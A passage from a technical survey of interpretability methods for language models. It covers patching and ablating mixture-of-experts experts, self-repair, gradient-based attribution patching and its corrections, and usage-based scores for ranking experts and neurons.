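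They kept a fact only if both of its endings were single tokens, the model got it right by a margin of at least 1, and the corruption lowered the metric by at least 0.5. Finding 256 usable facts took 390 records for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B. They used half the facts for discovery and held out the rest.

As the previous section described, they added noise to the subject, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. They then restored the normal output of one MoE layer at a time at the last token, and selected the layer that recovered most of the metric on the discovery facts. They did the same for single experts in that layer and, on the same facts, selected the regularly active expert with the largest average recovery.

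An expert's contribution in a run is the layer's output minus the layer's output without that expert:

u(e) = y − y without e.

Lu and colleagues kept the router's selection and the other gate weights as they were, so u(e) is simply the expert's weighted output, and it is zero if the router didn't select the expert. The patch they added to the noised run was u(e) from the normal run minus u(e) from the noised run. They compared the selected expert with others that were active in the same layer on the same fact:

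specificity = recovery from the selected expert − average recovery from the other active experts in the comparison.

The held-out facts gave these averages:

| | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Recovery from the whole layer | +0.901 | +0.457 |
| Recovery from the selected expert | +0.463 | +0.099 |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

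The 51.4 per cent mentioned earlier is the share of the layer's recovery that came from expert 69, the selected expert in Qwen3. The noise lowered the metric by about 5.7 on average, and the layer recovered only 16 per cent of that drop and the expert 8 per cent. Restoring the expert made the true ending more probable for 67 per cent of the facts, but never made it the model's top prediction.

Within those limits the finding is solid. Expert 69 came first in all 25 combinations of five random splits and five activity thresholds. Inserting its contribution from a different fact gave a recovery of −0.032, so the expert carries something specific to each fact, not just a general boost to the last token. Gate weight and output size don't fully explain its advantage. Against the active expert with the closest gate weight, the advantage was +0.459. It shrank to +0.188 when Lu and colleagues also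 scaled the two patches to the same length, so size explains part of it. The expert's usefulness also varies with the kind of fact. Its specificity was +1.35 for where people worked and +0.78 for citizenship, but about zero for genre and negative for the positions that athletes play. Each of these averages covers fewer than ten facts.

In Mixtral the comparison is always with the one other expert that the router selected, so the negative specificity means that this partner recovered more on average. Restoring both together recovered +0.461, about the same as restoring the whole layer, but this follows almost automatically because the layer's output is their sum. The selected pair also beat random pairs by 0.303, though this is an easy test because many random pairs include an expert that was inactive in both runs and so has nothing to restore. A stricter test, possible for 70 facts, used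 only experts that had been active in the normal run or the noised one. The selected pair still beat the average alternative by 0.176, so in Mixtral only the pair is specific.

The contrast may come from the number of experts, as Lu and colleagues hypothesise, since Mixtral has far fewer and broader ones, but the two models also differ in their training data, tokenisers and much else. The results also cover only one direction of patching. They show that expert 69 can restore part of a damaged fact, but not whether the undamaged model needs it. Deleting it would make the router select another expert in its place, and the outcome could be quite different.

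### Backup and redundancy

The duplicate components in the earlier four-component example each had an ablation score of 0. Two components with outputs a = b = 3 also score 0 each when the metric is m = max(a, b), because removing either one leaves m at 3, although removing both lowers it by 3. Denoising would find them, since restoring either one when both are zero brings m back to 3.

Now let b = 2. Removing a lowers m by 1, a third of the effect one might expect, and removing b still changes nothing unless a is already gone. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. When researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, backup heads later in the network start to copy it instead.

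McGrath and colleagues looked for such self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers and measured the direct effect of every other layer, meaning what it adds to the logit of the model's top prediction without passing through later layers. After an ablation, one later attention layer often increased its direct effect, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top prediction's logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis was that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. This model was trained without dropout, so that can't be the whole explanation.

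Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

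Some of this involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a scale factor that grows with the total's length. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, so everything that remains is scaled up. If r is the old scale factor divided by the new one, and nothing else changes downstream, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in the head's direct effect.

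If the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. With r = 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they treat as rough. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, r was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resampled ablation and in every case with zero ablation. They therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale factor at its original value.

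Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by 0.3. Whether ablation underestimates the head here is debatable, because the head's direct effect is 1 but its net effect is only 0.3. The net effect is the better measure for predicting what happens if the head is removed, and the direct effect is better for finding which component writes the answer.

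Rushing and Nanda are fairly relaxed about how much self-repair distorts a ranking, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and a component that loses 70 per cent of a large effect still stands out. They worry more about borderline components and cases where the repair is complete. Mueller is more concerned, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, and single ablations would then systematically miss those kinds. But he also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown a case in a large language model where several components were active at once and each was fully sufficient, as in the example with a = b = 3. The effects of duplicated components more often add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own.

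Ablating the two components in the example together exposes both, but the number of tests grows quickly when this is done across a whole model. The 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B form about 19 million pairs and 39 billion triples. At ten runs per second, testing every pair on 500 prompts would take about 30 years. Understanding how even three components interact takes seven ablations: each alone, each pair, and all three. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this for eight triples of features in a model of gene activity. An earlier study in the same project had ablated 20 pairs of related features, and in every pair the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The features' effects overlapped, but neither feature in a pair masked the other's effect. With max(a, b), by contrast, the joint effect is larger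 than the sum, because it is 3 while the separate effects add up to 0.

Mueller proposes a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher ablates the components already found, checks whether ablating any others now affects the output, and adds those that do to the set. This finds backups like the one with b = 2, because the first component is detectable from the start. It fails when a = b, because neither component is detected in the first round. For that case, Mueller agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda that patching in both directions takes less computation. He extends the idea to behaviours without paired prompts by forcing a component to be active on inputs where it normally isn't.

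The search is smaller in an MoE layer, where eight active experts form only 28 pairs. It's feasible to test every pair within a layer that already looks important, although this would miss a backup in a later layer. Joint tests take more compute with optimal ablation, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated. Li and Janson therefore consider it intractable to fit new constants for every candidate set.

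## Gradients: estimating the effect without running every test

Testing every component exactly becomes impractical when the components are small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues calculate in *AtP* (2024) that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a single 1,024-token prompt if each neuron is counted separately at every token. Gradients can estimate all these effects at once. The estimates are often good enough to draw up a shortlist, but they fail in a few predictable ways, and MoE routing adds another.

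### Gradient size and gradient times change

People use the term "gradient score" for two different things. The gradient of the behaviour metric M with respect to a component's output is a vector of slopes, one for each number in that output. One score is the length of this vector, which is the fastest rate at which a small change to the output could move M. The other is gradient times change, the score already described for a single neuron, summed over all the numbers in the output. It estimates how far a particular intervention would move M, and whether up or down.

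Suppose that two components each output two numbers:

| Component | Slopes of M | Change made by the intervention | Length of gradient | Gradient times change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 0) | (0, 5) | 4 | 0 |
| Y | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.4 | 3 |

M is much more sensitive to X than to Y, but the intervention changes only the number in X that has no effect on M. Y therefore ranks first when components are ranked by the intervention's effect on M.

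The length of the gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a component's outputs were ten times larger and the weights applied to them ten times smaller, the model would compute the same thing, but the gradient would be a tenth as long. Gradient times change would stay the same, because the change would be ten times larger. The length has no sign either, so it can't separate components that support a behaviour from those that suppress it. The gradient's length is still a reasonable guide for steering, where the researcher can choose the direction of the change.

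*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces the history of the two scores. Early saliency maps used the gradient directly. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed multiplying the gradient by the input, which was simple and worked better. Interpretability researchers later rediscovered this product and named it attribution patching.

### Attribution patching as a Taylor expansion

Let a be a component's output on the clean prompt and a + δ its output on the corrupted prompt. Treat M as a function of this one output, with everything else about the clean run held fixed. A Taylor expansion gives

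M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. The exact noising score is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ.

One forward pass on each prompt gives a and δ for every component. The backward pass gives every gradient, because it works back from M through the whole network and computes the slope at each activation. For denoising, the backward pass starts from the corrupted run instead.

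The same formula can estimate zero and mean ablation, neither of which needs a corrupted prompt. Setting δ = −a estimates zero ablation, so the familiar score that multiplies activation by gradient is that estimate with the sign reversed. Setting δ to the mean activation minus a estimates mean ablation.

For an expert, δ is the change in the layer's output, so it depends on how the researcher handles the gate weights. In the earlier four-expert example, removing the second expert gives δ = −0.27 E₂ if the other weight stays the same, and δ = 0.27 E₁ − 0.27 E₂ after renormalising. Both gradient estimates equal the exact effects because M in that example was a straight-line function of the layer's output.

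Estimates can also be added together, so a head's score for the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each token, and a feed-forward block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Exact effects generally don't add up this way because they include interactions, which the estimates ignore. Kramár and colleagues expect the approximation to be better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, since replacing a small part usually changes less of the computation.

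Averaging over prompts can hide a component's effect. If a component raises M by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average score is zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging, which discards the sign.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient describes M only very close to the clean run. Suppose M = tanh(a), an S-shaped function that levels off just below 1 when a is large, and the intervention lowers a from 3 to 0. M falls from 0.995 to 0, so the true change is −0.995. The slope at a = 3 is only 0.0099, so the gradient estimate is 0.0099 × (−3) = −0.030. Because of this flattening, called saturation, the component appears to have only 3 per cent of its actual effect. If the intervention instead raises a from 0 to 3, the slope at a = 0 is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true change.

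Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the path:

estimated effect = δ × average slope between a and a + δ.

The average slope of tanh from 3 to 0 is 0.332, and multiplying it by the change in input, −3, gives the true change in output, −0.995. This works for any smooth function because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers estimate the average slope from a few points. Here, using the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −0.995, while using those at the start of each step gives −0.697.

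In the four-component example from the first section, component c had a slope of zero, although setting it to zero lowered M by 1. Integrated gradients correct this. As c goes from 1.5 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so c scores −1.5 × ⅔ = −1. The duplicates a and b still score zero if each moves alone, because the other keeps M at its maximum. But if both move from 2 to 0 together, the slope is 1 for the last quarter of the path, and each scores −2 × ¼ = −0.5. The two scores sum to the joint effect of −1, which single ablations miss.

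Kramár and colleagues found saturation in real attention heads. A head compares vectors called queries and keys, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier token. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to a key has almost no effect, but replacing the key can shift the attention entirely to another token. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys affected by this saturation. The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then use gradients only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

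A badly chosen metric can make attribution patching give every component a score of zero. This happens with the KL divergence between the patched and normal outputs, which is never negative and is zero when nothing has been patched. The divergence is therefore at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero. Averaging gradients along a path avoids the problem, since the gradient is no longer zero once the run has moved away from the clean prompt.

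### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to connections. For a connection from component u to a later component v,

score = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · slope of M with respect to v's input.

One set of passes is still enough to score every connection, because each score combines a change already recorded at u with a gradient already computed at v.

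*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines this with integrated gradients. The method blends the two prompts' token vectors in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the slopes. Mueller and colleagues distinguish this from a version that interpolates each layer's activations separately, which takes more passes. Blending the inputs changes every component at once, and a component's output may not move in a straight line from its clean value to its corrupted one. The individual scores are therefore no longer guaranteed to match exact patching.

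The different kinds of path also explain why researchers describe integrated gradients both as needing little compute and as needing a prohibitive amount. Blending the inputs creates a single path that can be used for all components at once. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that interpolating one head at a time, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters.

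*Beyond Patching* points out that all the variants for connections need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. In this respect they are no more convenient than exact patching.

### An inaccurate estimate that found the right connections

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), an early test of edge attribution patching, compared it with ACDC, a slower search that works through a network and uses activation patching to decide which connections to discard. The comparison used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs the task. Surprisingly, attribution patching recovered the known connections best on two of the tasks, while ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third.

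But the estimates were poor when Syed and colleagues compared them with exact patching on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function. A straight-line fit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27), and its slope of 0.531 suggests that the estimates were roughly twice the true effects. For the outliers they examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, so the initial gradient exaggerated the total change.

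The two findings are compatible because recovering a circuit only requires its connections to score higher than the others. Consider six connections, the first three of which belong to the circuit:

| Connection | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The R² is only 0.15, mainly because of the estimate for connection 3, but the same three connections rank highest in both columns. The estimated order within the circuit is wrong, which would matter to someone who wanted only the most important connection.

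ACDC removes connections as it goes, so its later decisions depend on its earlier ones, unlike in a ranking by exact effects. A simple ranking could therefore beat it without being more accurate about any one connection. The reference circuits were also made by people, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, so a method's score can rise or fall because of errors in them. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the network and then ACDC to search the remainder, which improved on attribution patching alone in the Python task.

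### Effects that cancel

If a component's direct effect on M and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel, a small error in either can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if a neuron's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

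Kramár and colleagues handle this with GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, then add the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers. In a ten-layer model where a single later layer produces the neuron's indirect effect, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The sum is 1.08, and dividing by nine gives 0.12. This returns the neuron to near its proper place in the ranking, but the method needs one backward pass per layer.

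Attribution patching with both GradDrop and the exact softmax is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for a single pair of prompts. Different effects tend to cancel on different prompts, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. For such averages, they suggest keeping only the softmax correction for heads and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

Components that gradient attribution scores too low are a much greater concern than those it scores too high. Exact patching of the top candidates reveals the overestimates, but a component left off the shortlist never gets tested. To check for missed components, researchers can patch random subsets of the unselected components together and compare the results for subsets with and without each one. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single missed component. The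 calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can't rule out redundant components that matter only in combination.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

The largest error in attribution patching is often the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang compute this term and add it to the estimate. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ without building the full matrix H, which would be enormous. They then take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

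Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the component itself, such as a neuron's activation function, can't replace the extra pass. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750 per cent. Most of the curvature comes from how later layers respond to the change.

When the change is large, a single correction may not be enough, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path into several steps and correct each one. For the tanh example the estimates are:

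| Method | Estimated change from a = 3 to a = 0 |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.030 |
| One second-order step | −0.118 |
| Integrated gradients, slopes at the start of five steps | −0.697 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.977 |
| Exact | −0.995 |

A single step can also overshoot. If a goes from 0.5 to 4.5, tanh(a) rises by 0.54. Attribution patching gives 3.15, and the second-order term changes this to −2.67, which is further from the truth and has the wrong sign. Something similar happened with Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects:

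| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but on factual recall most of the error remained. Integrated gradients did no better than the five-step correction on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where both still had an error of about 41 per cent on factual recall.

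Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M·δ|).

A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. For tanh at a = 3 the score is about 3, so the estimate would be flagged. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of those that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest exact effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

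The correction term differs for each component, so correcting the estimate for one head on one prompt takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching the head exactly takes a single forward pass. Once a researcher has picked out a head to study closely, it makes more sense to run the exact test. Second derivatives are more useful for understanding why a gradient estimate fails.

### Correcting the estimate with a few exact measurements

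Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead begin by testing a sample of components exactly. On a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. If the exact effects of four sampled neurons exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30, the median error is 0.03, and adding 0.03 to the estimates for the untested neurons should bring most of them closer to the truth. Adding the mean, 0.095, would overcorrect because of the one large error. They use the remaining exact tests on the neurons with the largest estimates.

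With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues applied the median error of the largest components to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

Adding the same number to the estimate for every untested component leaves those components in the same order, unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value. The method therefore helps most when the sizes of the effects matter. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

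Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next, so measurements on earlier prompts can correct the estimate of a component's average effect on later ones. For factual recall in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helps, the measurements would save as much work as they require after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on the indirect-object task, the same correction increased the error of the averages for Qwen2.5-7B by 52 per cent. The earlier measurements came mostly from components with large estimates, which may not have been typical. It would be prudent to check any such correction on held-out prompts before relying on it.

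### Why routing makes the output jump

All these corrections assume that M changes smoothly as the component changes. An MoE layer breaks this assumption, because its router either selects an expert or leaves it out.

A simple example is a layer with two experts that selects only the top-scoring one and gives it a gate weight of 1. The router scores are 1.00 and 0.98, and the experts' outputs are 2 and −1, so the layer outputs 2. If an intervention in an earlier layer raises the second score by 0.03, to 1.01, the router switches to the second expert and the output becomes −1, a change of −3. Raising the score by only 0.01 would leave the output at 2.

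The slope of the output with respect to the second score is zero both before and after the switch. Attribution patching therefore estimates no change along this route, even with the second-order correction, since a flat line has no curvature. Integrated gradients also fail because every sample along the path lands on a flat stretch, so the sampled slopes average to zero.

Making the gate weights depend smoothly on the scores doesn't remove the jump if the layer applies the softmax to both scores but still runs only the top expert. As the second score rises to 1.00, the output falls gradually from 0.505 × 2 = 1.01 to 1.00. It then jumps to −0.50 and falls gradually to 0.5025 × (−1) = −0.5025. Of the total change of −1.5125, integrated gradients recover only the two gradual parts, which add up to −0.0125, and miss the jump of −1.5.

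Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove the general version. If M is smooth except for a finite number of jumps, then

total change = sum of the smooth changes + sum of the jumps,

and taking more derivative samples brings the estimate closer to the first sum only. This holds even if the model recomputes its routing at every sample. A switch needn't cause a large jump, since two experts may have similar outputs or later layers may cancel the difference, so how much routing matters is a question for experiment.

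*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with integrated gradients. This method is supposed to be complete, meaning its scores add up to the total change in the metric. On an MoE model that recomputed its routing along the path, the discrepancy between the two stayed high and unstable as the number of steps grew. Freezing the routing reduced the discrepancy almost to zero on some architectures. On certain models with softmax routers, it didn't settle at a low value whether or not the routing was frozen, so freezing doesn't always work.

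### Measuring the cost of ignoring the switches

Xu and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from switches in two MoE models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. The models have 256 and 128 experts per layer, respectively, and use 8 for each token. The metric was the logit of the reference answer to a multiple-choice question minus the logit of its strongest competitor. They replaced an active expert with an inactive one at the last token of the prompt, in two or three chosen layers at once. They tried 32 combinations of these replacements on each of 24 questions and compared the measured effects with a second-order estimate that used five steps.

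In Qwen3.6 the average error was 0.0553, about half the size of a typical effect. The same replacements were then run again with the selection of experts in the other layers fixed to the original, while the gate weights and everything else could still change. The error of the five-step estimate fell to 0.000249 in Qwen3.6, and from 0.1215 to 0.001385 in Gemma4. The average effects of the replacements were still 91 and 93 per cent of their previous sizes, so the estimate did not become accurate merely because the effects were smaller.

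Holding the selection fixed changes the quantity being estimated, so this result doesn't mean that routing switches cause nearly all of an expert's effect. The gradient method appears to estimate the effect under fixed routing. In Qwen3.6, the measured effects under fixed routing and natural rerouting differed by 0.0583 on average, close to the estimate's error of 0.0553 relative to the natural effect. Gradients are therefore better suited to estimating what an expert contributed in the original run than to predicting how the model would behave without it.

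On eight combinations per question, increasing the number of steps from five to twenty hardly reduced the error, which went from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 in Gemma4. Expert switching was a common complication in Qwen3.6, occurring in at least one later layer in 91.5 per cent of combinations.

The correction that Xu and colleagues propose estimates the switches separately:

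1. Run the unmodified model once. Record the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that the router didn't select, and compute how each expert's contribution would affect later router scores and the final metric.
2. For a given replacement, estimate the new scores at the next router and apply the model's actual selection rule to them. Carry the effect of any switch forward to the routers after it.
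3. Repeat the calculation with the later selections held fixed.
4. Subtract the second result from the first, and add the difference to the ordinary second-order estimate.

The correction is not fitted to measured effects. In tests on a broader set of 158 questions, which included replacing single experts, it reduced the five-step estimate's error by 60 to 63 per cent in Qwen3.6 and by 22 to 47 per cent in Gemma4, depending on the source of the questions.

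The correction also improved the selection. Xu and colleagues counted how many of the five combinations with the largest measured effects appeared in the predicted top five. In Qwen3.6 this share rose from 63.3 to 79.2 per cent, or from about 3.2 combinations to 4.0, compared with 15.6 per cent for random choice. In Gemma4 it rose from 78.3 to 83.3 per cent, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the gain. Measuring each single replacement exactly and adding up the effects found only 69.2 per cent in Qwen3.6, because replacements in different layers interact.

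The correction currently takes longer than running the interventions. For the 32 combinations on one Qwen3.6 question, preparing the calculation took 67.3 seconds and computing the second-order estimates took another 44.3, whereas running the edited model on all 32 took 2.33 seconds. How much the correction reduces the error depends on numerical precision. The main results use 32-bit arithmetic, and in earlier 16-bit measurements on 56 questions the correction reduced the error in Qwen3.6 by only about 6 per cent.

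For an MoE model, it is therefore more practical to rank the experts with one backward pass per prompt and then run exact tests on the top-ranked ones, letting the router reroute tokens naturally if the aim is to remove those experts. This ranking can miss an expert whose removal causes an important change in routing, because its gradient score may be small. Also testing some randomly chosen active experts gives a rough estimate of how often that happens.

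## Counting how often and how strongly a component is used

Unlike gradients and ablations, usage statistics don't need a behaviour metric, because they only summarise which experts the router selects for each token, along with those experts' gate weights and outputs. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares four such scores, each requiring a single forward pass over the data.

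### Six scores for an expert

Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset and nᵢ the number of those tokens for which the router selects expert i. At each of these nᵢ tokens, gᵢ is the expert's gate weight and ‖Eᵢ‖ is the length of its output vector. The sums below run over only these nᵢ tokens.

Take two experts in one layer and a dataset of 1,000 tokens. The router selects expert A for 400 tokens, always with a gate weight of 0.15, and A's output has length 2. It selects expert B for 20 tokens, with a gate weight of 0.4, and B's output has length 15.

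| Score | Formula | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing frequency | nᵢ / T | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Gate mass | (1/T) Σ gᵢ | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Expert activation norm (EAN) | Σ ‖Eᵢ‖ | 800 | 300 |
| Mean gate weight when selected | (1/nᵢ) Σ gᵢ | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Mean activation norm (MAN) | (1/nᵢ) Σ ‖Eᵢ‖ | 2 | 15 |
| Router-weighted activation norm (REAP) | (1/nᵢ) Σ gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ | 0.3 | 6 |

Expert A ranks first by routing frequency, gate mass and EAN, and expert B ranks first by the other three measures. Both write the same total amount, with Σ gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ equal to 120, but A spreads it over many tokens while B concentrates it in a few.

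Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, bring such scores under one formula:

score = (1 / nᵢᵇ) Σ gᵢ^α ‖Eᵢ‖^β.

With b = 1, the score is an average over the expert's own tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often the expert is used. With b = 0, it is a sum over those tokens. The exponents α and β apply to the gate weight and the length of the output vector, and setting either to zero removes that factor. Written as (b, α, β), REAP is (1, 1, 1), MAN is (1, 0, 1) and EAN is (0, 0, 1). Routing frequency is (0, 0, 0) divided by T, which is the same for every expert and so doesn't affect the ranking.

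Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues designed REAP (*REAP the Experts*, 2025) to limit the damage from deleting an expert. When expert j is deleted, the router replaces it with another expert, i, whose gate weight is at most gⱼ. Apart from the rescaling of the other gate weights, the layer's output then changes by at most gⱼ(‖Eⱼ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖). The substitute varies from token to token, but a small gⱼ limits its effect too. Lasby and colleagues average over the tokens routed to each expert, since a sum could rank a specialist near the bottom just because the router seldom selects it.

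Liu and colleagues ranked the experts of four models by Σ gᵢ‖Eᵢ‖, which measures only the update lost when an expert is removed. They then ranked them by the exact change in the layer's output, which also includes the effects of the substitute expert and the rescaled gate weights. The lowest quarter or half of the experts usually overlapped by at least 95 per cent between the two rankings, and by about 85 per cent in the worst case. The statistic is therefore a good guide to how much the layer's output would change, but the model's predictions may not change in proportion.

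A ranking depends more on the dataset when the score counts how often each expert is used. Liu and colleagues scored the same experts on general web text, code and mathematics. The three lists of lowest-ranked experts agreed much better when the score removed frequency by averaging over each expert's own tokens, and best when it also left out the gate weight. They recommend MAN, which leaves out both, for shrinking a model that must stay good at everything, and scores that keep both for preserving one known task. Finding the components behind a behaviour is closer to the second case, because a score that ranks experts in much the same way on code as on web text is little help in finding the experts specific to code.

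Averages over an expert's own tokens are also unreliable when those tokens are few. An expert that the router selects only twice in the whole dataset could top the MAN ranking because those two tokens are unusual. A minimum count, like the one Lu and colleagues imposed, guards against this.

All six scores measure each expert separately. Tseng and colleagues also record the product gᵢgⱼ‖Eᵢ‖‖Eⱼ‖ for every pair of experts active on the same token. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 routed experts per layer, the averages for pairs were about a third as large as those for single experts, so joint contributions are far from negligible. But the product uses the outputs' lengths and not their directions, so it is the same whether the two outputs reinforce each other or cancel.

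### How often a neuron fires

A researcher can measure how often each neuron in a dense model fires, meaning the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. If a neuron fires much more often on one kind of text than on another, that suggests it has something to do with one of them.

*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) applies this idea to languages. For each neuron, the method measures the firing frequency pₖ on text in each language k, divides by the total to get shares qₖ that add up to one, and computes their entropy:

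entropy = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and 5 per cent of tokens in each of English and German. Dividing each rate by the sum of the three gives shares of 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, which have an entropy of 0.51. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Low entropy therefore means a neuron is specific to one language or a few.

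A neuron that fired a hundred times less often in every language would also have an entropy of 0.51, even though it would hardly ever fire. The method therefore requires a minimum firing frequency in at least one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that the original method set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing frequencies and selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach for programming languages. The minimum came to 53.1 per cent of tokens in CodeLlama 7B and 55.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 400 neurons remained.

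The word "specific" is slightly too strong. A neuron that fires equally often in French and Spanish and never in ten other languages has an entropy of only 0.69, so it can count as specific to both. A neuron that seems specific to Russian may be responding to Cyrillic letters rather than to the language. This would fit the conclusion in the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same score.

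Firing frequency ignores the size of the activation and the length of the vector that the neuron writes. For neurons inside experts, Zhou and colleagues use a score that includes both:

score = ‖w‖ √(Σ (g a)²),

where a is the neuron's activation, g is its expert's gate weight and w is the neuron's output vector. The sum runs over all tokens, with g equal to zero where the router doesn't select the expert. Squaring gives extra weight to the tokens on which the neuron contributes most. The results on neurons for medicine and code in the first section rest on this score.

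### What else shapes the numbers

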